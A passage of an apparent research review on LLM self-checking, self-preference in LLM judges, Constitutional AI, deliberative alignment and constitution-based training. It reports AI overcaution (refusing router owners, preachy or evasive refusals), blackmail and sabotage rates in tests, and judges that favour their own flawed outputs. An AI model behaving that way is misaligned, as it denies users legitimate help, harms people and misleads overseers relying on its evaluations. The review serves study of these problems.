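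Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three open-weight models check step-by-step solutions that the models had not written. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions that people have marked for errors. Each model checked one solution, followed a request to repair anything it had flagged, and then checked an unrelated solution with that exchange still in the context. The request had five wordings. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the models flagged correct solutions as wrong less often than they did after an equally long exchange on another subject. The rate fell by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points.

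The models also missed slightly more real errors. For one of the wordings, the table compares checks made without any earlier exchange to checks made after a repair.

| Model | False alarms on correct solutions | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% |

The models had to be more suspicious before they reported an error, but their ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones did not measurably change. The experiment was less sensitive to changes in that ability, so it could have missed a small one. Khullar and colleagues did not find this kind of leniency in GPT-5's code ratings.

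For these models, the shift was arguably an improvement. One researcher reviewed 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 plainly wrong. But the benefit depends on what the developer wants. Suppose Ministral checks 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones at the rates in the table. After a repair it accepts about 262 right answers, up from 216, but also 13 wrong ones, up from 9. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 95.9% to 95.3%. The shift helps a developer who pays for needless repairs but slightly hurts one who relies on the accepted answers.

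Apparent authorship had little effect on the models' judgments. The researchers labelled the earlier exchange as the model's own or another model's, and placed it in the model's turn or the user's. For the two Qwen models, false-alarm rates in the four versions were within one percentage point of each other. But Ministral raised more false alarms when the exchange was in its own turn, the opposite of what we would expect from self-attribution bias.

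The model also does not seem to copy the tone of its earlier verdict, since Ministral became even more lenient, by 4 to 6 points, after an exchange in which it had reported an error. The part of the exchange that mattered most varied between models, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not propose a single mechanism. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen models started with far fewer false alarms, about 6%, and an earlier repair still reduced them by nearly a fifth.

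The shift doesn't go in the same direction in every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models in advance because their false-alarm rates hardly changed even when the models were explicitly asked to be lenient or strict. One of the two raised slightly more false alarms after a repair. A developer who measures a reviewer's error rates on isolated examples may therefore get the wrong rates for a reviewer that works through a queue in a single conversation, and can't assume whether the measured rates will be too high or too low.

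## Whether models prefer their own output

A judge in a new context can't see who wrote a text, but it may still prefer text similar to what it would have written. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from others. It can mislead a developer who has a critic choose between the generator's answer and an alternative, or who uses one model's ratings to compare several models.

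### Why a win rate can't measure self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over a competitor's, but this rate also depends on how good the judge's own answers are. Suppose a strong model writes the better answer to 80 of 100 questions and, as judge, always picks the better answer. It picks its own answer 80% of the time and has no bias. A weak model writes the better answer to only 20 of 100 questions but picks its own on 35. Its rate is less than half the strong model's, yet it picked its own answer at least 15 times when the competitor's was better.

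*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far win rates and bias can diverge. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from American physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave it. One place corresponds to about 14 percentage points of win rate, so the other judges' rankings can be converted into a win rate for each model.

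| Model | Win rate by its own ranking | Places higher than outside judges put it | Win rate by outside judges' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | 20% |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above nearly 90% of competing answers, while the other judges put them in the middle. Opus had the highest win rate, but the other judges mostly agreed with it.

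Raw scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher, presumably because it scored its competitors even more strictly.

Physicians have not finished rating the answers, so a judge that ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do may have detected a strength they missed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the eight rankings differ and so can't all be correct.

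### Justified and harmful preference

If researchers know which answer is better, they can count a judge's good and bad choices separately. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call a preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is the better one and illegitimate when it is the worse one. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, j the share of those on which it picks its own, and h the share of the remaining questions on which it picks its own. Then

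win rate − a = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − j).

Suppose the strong model from the first example makes some mistakes as a judge. It picks its own answer on 76 of the 80 questions where that answer is better, and on 8 of the 20 where it is worse. Its win rate is 84%, only 4 points above the correct 80%, because the four better answers it rejected offset half of the eight worse ones it picked. The harmful rate, h, is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

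A developer should worry about the harmful rate, h, but it doesn't show that the judge favours its own work. The model answered those 20 questions badly, so it may not know enough to recognise a better answer, and a judge that chose at random would have a harmful rate of 50%.

### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between summaries. When two models each compared their own summary with the other's, the probabilities they gave to their own added up to more than 1. For instance, GPT-4 might give its own summary 0.7 while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5, which can't both be right.

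Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well each recognised its own summaries, and each model's preference for its own summaries changed roughly in proportion. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

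Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that familiarity is enough. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If a text has n tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ after reading the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If a model assigned every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text would have a perplexity of 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, but text from other sources can too.

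Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbots' responses. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than human judges did, and about equally whether or not they had written the responses themselves. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

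Familiarity is also hard to separate from shared errors. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty will assign that year a higher probability than the correct one, whoever wrote the text.

### Comparing a judge's bad answers with other models' bad answers

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether authorship matters, using questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's. They replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and had the judge choose again. If a judge picks its own bad answer 45% of the time and the third model's bad answer 40% of the time, at most 5 percentage points can come from self-preference.

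Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the harmful preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives simple averages across the judges on each task.

| Task | Judges | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Range of excess across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
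| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 11 | 49% | 7 points | −13 to 23 |
| Competition mathematics | 11 | 39% | 2 points | −5 to 20 |
| Short programs | 11 | 33% | 4 points | 0 to 10 |
| General requests | 8 | 38% | 7 points | −2 to 23 |
| Truthfulness questions | 3 | 35% | 11 points | 9 to 12 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | 5 points | 3 to 8 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −3 points | −8 to 7 |
| News summaries | 2 | 48% | −21 points | −23 to −18 |

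Some large biases don't show up in the averages. On MMLU, the excess rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 points at 72 billion. But larger models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be more convincing than the ones that replaced them.

The control has a related weakness on the news summaries. It ensures that both answers lost to the same competitor, but not that they were equally bad. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior summaries than the replacements, which seems to contradict Panickssery and colleagues, but the replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better summaries. Results were similar when the replacements were limited to those with the same wrong answer as the judge's, which suggests that this weakness is less of a concern for questions with definite answers.

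The 89.6% is still a problem for developers, because a judge that picks bad answers when it can't assess the question lets errors through just as a biased one does. The finding mostly affects the choice of remedy, since hiding authorship or changing the style won't help a judge that lacks the knowledge.

### When a program can check the criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gave twelve judges rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, because vague instructions might allow more self-preference. In one experiment the criteria were simple instructions, such as using no commas, and in another they were 5,685 hidden tests for programming problems. A program checked whether each output actually met each criterion.

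The researchers divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but few significantly so. On code, most were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, the open model GPT-oss-120B had 6.0 and GPT-5 had 20.

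GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. With the same 19-point difference, a judge that passes 50% of other models' failures and 69% of its own has a ratio of only 1.4.

GPT-5's mistakes are also harder to spot. A majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as failures by models from other families. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's own ratio stayed between 7 and 15, except on the easiest outputs, where it passed none of its own failures. Difficulty therefore explains part of the result but probably not most of it.

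Pombal and colleagues also tested the two explanations from 2024 on the nine open-weight judges. For the outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio on code was 1.48, compared with a simple average of about 1.8 for these judges on all outputs. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the bias, but not all of it. The test provides little evidence about less predictable text, because few of the judges' own outputs fell into that range. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found only a modest role for perplexity. When judges chose between answers in different languages, perplexity had a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 with their preference, which accounts for about 9–16% of the variation.

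Whether a judge recognised its own output made a clearer difference. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written an output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits Panickssery's explanation, but the outputs a model recognises may also be the ones that contain its most typical mistakes.

Chae and colleagues removed writing style in the story-element experiment described earlier. A simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made a selection about half the time, so each model had recognisable tastes. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the best selections also scored well with other judges. After the researchers controlled for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same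 scores, the difference was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale. Style therefore seems important to self-preference, at least on this task. Judges don't need labels to favour their own output, since Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places.

### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored the models' answers to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each model then chose twice between its own answer and another model's, with the order reversed the second time. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times.

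LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently picked its own answer for 74.1% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 19.3%. When both answers came from other models, LongCat consistently picked an answer the researchers had designated in advance 43.4% of the time, and Claude did so 42.2% of the time. Subtracting these baselines gives a bias of +31 percentage points for LongCat and −23 for Claude. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly disfavoured them.

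Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's bias and the quality of its answers. Of the 13 models that could reliably spot a clearly better answer, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that smarter models aren't fairer judges and may be more biased, but the data support the first claim better than the second.

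The size of the bias is less certain. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, over twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Only one answer in a pair can win both times, so the baseline averages half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge favours. If LongCat favours detailed answers and writes them, the method counts that preference as self-preference.

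### Preference leakage

A judge's preference for its own style can extend to models that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a judge that favours a model trained on text from the judge itself, from an ancestor or descendant of the judge, or from another model in the same family. The trained model picks up features of its teacher's writing, which the judge then rewards. The bias appeared across several models and benchmarks. It is hard to detect from outside because, as Tech Times notes, most developers don't disclose where their training data came from.

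Models may show some preference for related models' output even without such training. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

Leakage matters for any critic that helped train the generator it judges. Suppose a company fine-tunes a small coding agent on a larger model's solutions to programming problems, then has the larger model review the agent's patches. The two models have different weights, and the reviewer works in a new context. But the agent has learned to write code like the larger model's and has picked up some of its misconceptions. The reviewer's approval is now weaker evidence that a patch works, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

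The same reviewer's scores may also overstate how much the training helped. Suppose that before training, the reviewer and an unrelated judge both give the agent's patches an average of 6 out of 10. Afterwards, the reviewer gives them 7.5 and the unrelated judge gives them 6.8. About half of the reviewer's 1.5-point increase could come from leakage, or the reviewer might have detected real improvements that the other judge missed. Running the patches against hidden tests would help the developer tell which.

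### Attempts to reduce the bias

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced it in some models and increased it in others, especially Qwen models. In the test with simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 by default and about 1.6 at all three reasoning levels they tried.

Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote of the five choices. Their bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 70% and the other three judges' fell far less.

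Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, much as Tsui's experiment did when it pushed them along the direction for the speaker's turn. Researchers can compare a judge's activations when it wrongly picks its own answer with those when it chooses correctly, then subtract the average difference while it judges. Roytburg and others proposed steering against self-preference in 2025. Pombal and colleagues suggest that removing the bias may require a method like this, because giving judges clear criteria didn't remove it.

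If most of the recorded mistakes come from questions the judge can't assess, the direction will mainly represent uncertainty, and subtracting it may leave the self-preference in place. To avoid this, researchers would need to record cases where the judge picks its own bad answer but rejects another model's equally bad one.

### How much self-preference remains on different tasks

With the best available controls, self-preference is usually small on tasks with definite answers. In Roytburg's comparisons it averaged 2 points in mathematics, 4 in code and 7 on knowledge questions, where it exceeded 20 points for one judge. GPT-5's results on code are the main sign that a much stronger judge can have a large bias even when a program can check the answer.

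Open-ended tasks seem to leave more room for self-preference, but the evidence is weaker because the reference is usually other models' opinions. Pombal and colleagues also tested their judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, using a majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 added about 4.6 points out of 100 to its own score, after accounting for its general leniency. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed itself 1.46 times as often as it passed Claude. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on itself, passing its own failures 0.71 times as often as those of unrelated models. Across the judges, self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

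In the test with simple instructions, self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one output against the criteria. A critic that only accepts or rejects the generator's work may therefore be less affected than one that chooses between the generator's answer and another model's.

In the medical rankings, the average bias varied more across judges (from 0.3 to 2.9 places) than across specialities (from 0.9 to 1.5 places). A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured in one model will be similar in another, even on the same task.

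## Self-revision under a written constitution

Good conduct can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so a developer who wants a model to criticise its own conduct has to supply a standard. In Constitutional AI, that standard comes from outside the model, as a list of principles that people write. But the model itself decides what the principles mean and when its answers break them, so the judgement is not independent.

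Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label which answers were harmful. They began with a 52-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests too.

### From a first answer to a revision

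One of their demonstration prompts is a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The helpful model's response was practical advice, such as going when the store is busy and taking small items without security tags.

The procedure then draws one of 16 principles at random. Each consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. A typical pair is to identify ways in which the model's last response is harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the response without that content. The model's first critique was that its response had given practical advice on committing a crime. Its revision advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. The revised answer then replaces the original, and the cycle repeats with a newly drawn principle, four times in all.

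The later rounds went less well. In the second critique, the model called its answer perfect, and the revision hardly changed it. The third critique was that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the fourth revision dropped the point about the law.

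One of the 16 principles concerns content that may be inappropriate for young children, and the procedure had probably selected it here. The model seems to have taken this principle to mean that the user was a child. The same model then wrote the revision and did not correct the mistake.

For fine-tuning, Bai and colleagues pair each original prompt with the revised answers from all four rounds. They train a fresh pretrained model on these pairs and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, but not on the critiques. If the grocery prompt were in the training set, the new model would learn from an answer that omits the law, but the data would not show that the omission was because of an imaginary child.

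### From revisions to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, a principle from a second set of 16 and the two answers, marked A and B. The probabilities it gives to A and B become the label. If it gives A four times the probability of B, the label is 80% for A and 20% for B.

Bai and colleagues then use these labels and people's judgments of helpfulness to train a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons. Its scores are the reward in the reinforcement learning that follows.

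Suppose two answers to the grocery prompt differ mainly in whether they mention the law, and the procedure draws the principle favouring age-appropriate and family-friendly answers. A feedback model that made the earlier mistake would choose the answer that doesn't mention the law, and the preference model would learn to score legal warnings slightly lower. The finished model's answer did mention that stealing is illegal, so either this mistake was rare or other principles outweighed it.

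The feedback model is more independent than the first-stage critic, which critiques its own answer within the same conversation. It is usually a pretrained model without the assistant's fine-tuning, but models with similar pretraining probably share many misconceptions. In a variant where the feedback model reasons before choosing, Bai and colleagues use the helpful model itself. In both cases, the feedback model's weights stay fixed while the assistant trains, which avoids the drift that can occur when a model is trained on its own changing scores.

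| Stage | Supplied by people | Supplied by models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Judgments of helpfulness | The answers people compared |
| Harmful prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Critique and revision | 16 principles and some worked examples | First answers, critiques and revisions |
| Fine-tuning | 135,296 ordinary requests | All the answers in the training data |
| Preference labels | 16 principles and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | 182,831 harmlessness comparisons |
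| Reinforcement learning | No new judgments | Scores and about 965,000 more prompts |
| Final test | Comparisons of finished models | The answers people compared |

### How a misreading reaches the weights

In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose instead that she asks how to get back into her own router after losing the password. Under one principle, the critic looks for assistance with crimes such as hacking. If the model treats any way around a password as hacking, its critique flags the instructions for getting back in, and its revision removes them. Fine-tuning then trains the model to refuse, and a feedback model with the same misconception prefers the refusal. The finished assistant refuses to help people get into their own routers, although the principle is about crime.

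Cases where the model mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one are harder to find than the reverse, because the model writes no objection and the answer goes into the training data as a "revision".

A person could read some of the critiques, but there are about 731,000 of them, four for each of 182,831 prompts. A misreading that affects one critique in a thousand would appear in about 730 of them. Someone who checked 100 at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one.

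Bai and colleagues found that drawing on all 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one principle for every label. This should help with a quirk that depends on the wording of a single principle. It helps much less with a misconception about passwords, because the same model applies all 16 principles and the misconception can affect its judgment under any of them.

People did catch one systematic fault. After too much reinforcement learning, models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers to harmful prompts, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and over-reactive answers, which seemed to help. They were acting as outside readers, but only of the finished answers, where this fault was easy to see. A test made up of harmful requests wouldn't reveal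 a tendency to refuse requests from router owners.

### Whether the written critique matters

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. A preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness scored both versions. Revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher for smaller models, but the critique made no noticeable difference for larger ones.

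The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. But its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The instruction to remove harmful content may have been enough to produce a better answer, much as Claude 3 Haiku corrected mathematics answers whose errors it hadn't detected. Similarly, one of the worked examples in the prompt includes a critique that arson "should be condoned", presumably a mistake for "condemned", and the revision that follows still advises against arson.

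The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The comparison weakens that argument. If removing the critique hardly changes the average score, readers may learn little from the critique about why the model changed its answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, describes a similar problem in model judges, which can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons because developers train and test them on the verdict alone.

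Adding principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, so the revisions may have relied mostly on the model's general idea of harm. But average scores can't show whether a particular principle mattered on the few prompts it was written for. The harmlessness scores also don't measure the helpfulness lost in revision. They rose with each round, while scores from a preference model trained only on helpfulness fell.

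### Results with the original models

The final test did use outside readers. Crowdworkers talked with pairs of models and chose the better response each time. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm.

The comparison, however, gave the constitutional models an advantage. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The rival model was trained on human labels from an earlier period, when workers had not received that instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. When asked about the grocery store, the rival replied only that it was sorry and wouldn't respond. Some of its disadvantage therefore came from the change in instructions, and a fair test would have required people to relabel the training data under the new ones.

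### Replications with small models

Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has about a sixth as many parameters as the original model. Attacks designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71% for the same model without constitutional training. The often-quoted improvement of about 40% is relative to that 71% baseline. Helpfulness fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 on a ten-point scale. Most of the loss came in the second turn of the test conversations, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first.

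The finished model also sometimes ended an answer by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this fault to the first stage, where many of the model's revisions contained repeated emojis. The model had been asked to remove only harmful content, so the critique step left the emojis in. Fine-tuning on these revisions then taught the model to repeat itself.

In the second stage, GPT-4o chose the preferred answers, so this replication had an outside reader. But GPT-4o was only asked to pick the less harmful answer, and a separate reader given the same narrow question can easily let the same fault through. Because GPT-4o was involved, the fall in successful attacks also can't be credited to self-criticism alone.

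Zhang describes the repetition as model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated text. Zhang also suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but testing one model at one size can't establish that. The training data had an identifiable defect, and Zhang proposes having a more capable model clean up the revisions before fine-tuning.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, tested only the critique and revision step, without training, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers first suppressed refusals by removing one direction from the models' activations, then gave the models 90 harmful prompts, 15 in each of six categories.

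Both Llama-based models became much less harmful after revision, and the one distilled from R1 produced no harmful answers in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little, often because they failed to identify the harm in their own answers. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 more often identified the problem but kept the harmful content and added a warning.

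Gemma and Qwen could still recognise harm in multiple-choice questions. After the alteration, Qwen correctly answered 82% of the questions about illegal activities. The R1-based model correctly answered only 77%, although it was far better at revising its own answers. Recognising harm in multiple-choice questions therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will object to harm in its own answers.

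The alteration damaged some models more than others, which complicates the comparison. On a test of everyday moral judgment, Qwen fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance, while the Llama-based models barely changed. That damage may explain Qwen's weakness as a critic. If so, one change to the weights both disabled the generator's refusals and weakened the critic that should have compensated for their loss. The change would not have affected a critic with separate weights.

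### A judge with the text and a generator without it

Constitutional AI uses principles to generate training data, but the final assistant learns what they require only from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of its safety policies.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it puts the relevant policy in the model's instructions. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
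3. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI filters out poor ones. It then deletes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to learn to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge, still with access to the policies, scores the model's answers.

In one example, a user encodes a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. OpenAI's o1 model decodes it, finds that the user wants a payment method the police can't trace, recalls the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at avoiding harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. The test compares whole models, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of a judge that can see the policy.

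Access to the written policy should help a judge most in correcting errors in the generator's recall of it. Suppose a policy allows general information about a drug's side effects but forbids instructions for making the drug. If the generator recalls only a ban on discussing drugs, it will refuse a question about side effects, and a judge with the text can mark the refusal as a mistake. But if a user asks for one step of the synthesis without naming the drug, and both models treat it as an ordinary chemistry question, rereading the policy won't help the judge, because neither model has identified the request as one the policy covers.

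*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the stronger objection that OpenAI lets the model partly design its own training criteria and then uses it to judge its own outputs. The first charge needs qualification, since people wrote the policies, but it holds where the policies leave a case open, because the training examples then depend on how the model settles it. The essay's main worry is about using the method as the primary way to align much more capable models, which o1's test results don't address.

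### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains its reasons. In the announcement, Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to generate data that future versions can train on. This data includes documents about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers.

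*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuning it on conversations and finishing with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the documents and stories together cut a model's blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

Their method for writing conversations is the closest successor to the 2022 procedure. Claude invents a user with an ethical dilemma and drafts advice. A new instance of Claude then receives the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the advice to fit that section better. A model trained on the results took harmful actions, such as blackmail or sabotage, in about 1% of tests. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the starting model's 22%.

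This is strong evidence that self-revision can work. The model rewrites existing text in a new context, and seems able to write better advice this way than it gives unprompted. The improvement also appeared in tests very different from the training conversations. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare Claude's rewrites with rewrites by a person or another company's model, so we can't tell from the experiment what a different reader would have added.

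Another of their experiments shows how a critic is weakened by sharing the generator's blind spot. They generated conversations in which Claude could reach a goal by unethical means, and kept those where it behaved well for training. When a prompted model selected the conversations, training on them reduced harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by a preference model's scores worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in such situations.

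Knowing the constitution doesn't guarantee that a model adopts it. Models trained on the documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues say that developers still need a way to ensure that reinforcement learning rewards are consistent with the constitution.

The standard is no longer wholly external either. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, several Claude models contributed to the document, along with many people. Anthropic decides what goes into it, but those models may have been less likely to object to an omission that seemed natural to them. The document can also shape the model that interprets it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning them, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning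 could adopt different values depending on the specification.

### A public standard without an independent reader

The best argument for a written constitution is that people can read it. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can infer from them what the developer was trying to teach. With a public constitution, a user who gets a strange answer can check whether the developer intended it. (OpenAI describes the policies used in deliberative alignment as internal, so its method doesn't automatically have this advantage.) Developers can also change a principle without collecting new labels, and fewer people have to provoke a model into writing disturbing material.

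A single model is also more consistent than a crowd. Suppose 100 people each label an equal share of the data, and one of them thinks that any question about passwords is about hacking. That mistake affects at most 1% of the labels, and the other labels on such questions will largely outweigh it. If one model labels everything and makes the same mistake, it gets all those questions wrong in the same way, and the preference model will learn the mistake as if it were part of the constitution.

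Human readers can share a mistake too. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers were independent of the model, but they still trained it to evade legitimate questions. Constitutional AI largely fixed this, which was possible because the researchers had read the evasive answers and disliked them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that by reducing the need for human feedback, their method makes it easier to deploy models that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed.

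Anthropic's move from short principles to explained values makes it matter more who interprets the text. Yuval Shany's analysis, summarised in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describes the new constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. Two readers will usually agree on whether an answer breaks a rule against helping with biological weapons, but they may well disagree on whether it shows good judgment. When they disagree, the behaviour the model learns depends on whose reading produced the training data. Anthropic reasonably argues that rigid rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, but the change also makes the published text a less complete account of what the model was taught.

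After the new constitution came out, about 15 people who work on AI safety met to discuss it. Their recommendations, in *Three Ways to Make Claude's Constitution Better*, include more transparency about how Anthropic trains Claude's character. Kutasov and colleagues have since published one of their training conversations, chosen at random. In it, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks how far automatic defences should go without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and lists what the operators should settle first. Outsiders can compare that advice with their own reading of the constitution. They would need about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a misreading that affects one in a thousand.

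## Training a generator to do its verifier's work

A model has to rely heavily on its own judgment to apply a constitution, but less so to check mathematics, because many problems have an answer key and experts can mark proofs. A developer can train a model to judge its own mathematics against those answers and marks, then remove them and measure how well the model still judges.

### Critics that wrote for human reviewers

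This work grew out of earlier attempts at OpenAI to help people review what models write. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one model to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw and describe the flaw. Reviewers who saw eight of its comments found about 50% more flaws. When someone had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the comments and 27% without.

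Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could describe every flaw it could detect. They chose between two summaries using either the model's yes-or-no judgments or its written critiques, after people had marked which critiques were valid and serious. The yes-or-no judgments led to better choices, and the gap was no smaller in larger models, so the model may detect flaws that it doesn't describe. Another possibility they mention is that the model recognised a careless writer's style and guessed that there was a flaw somewhere. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques led to better choices.

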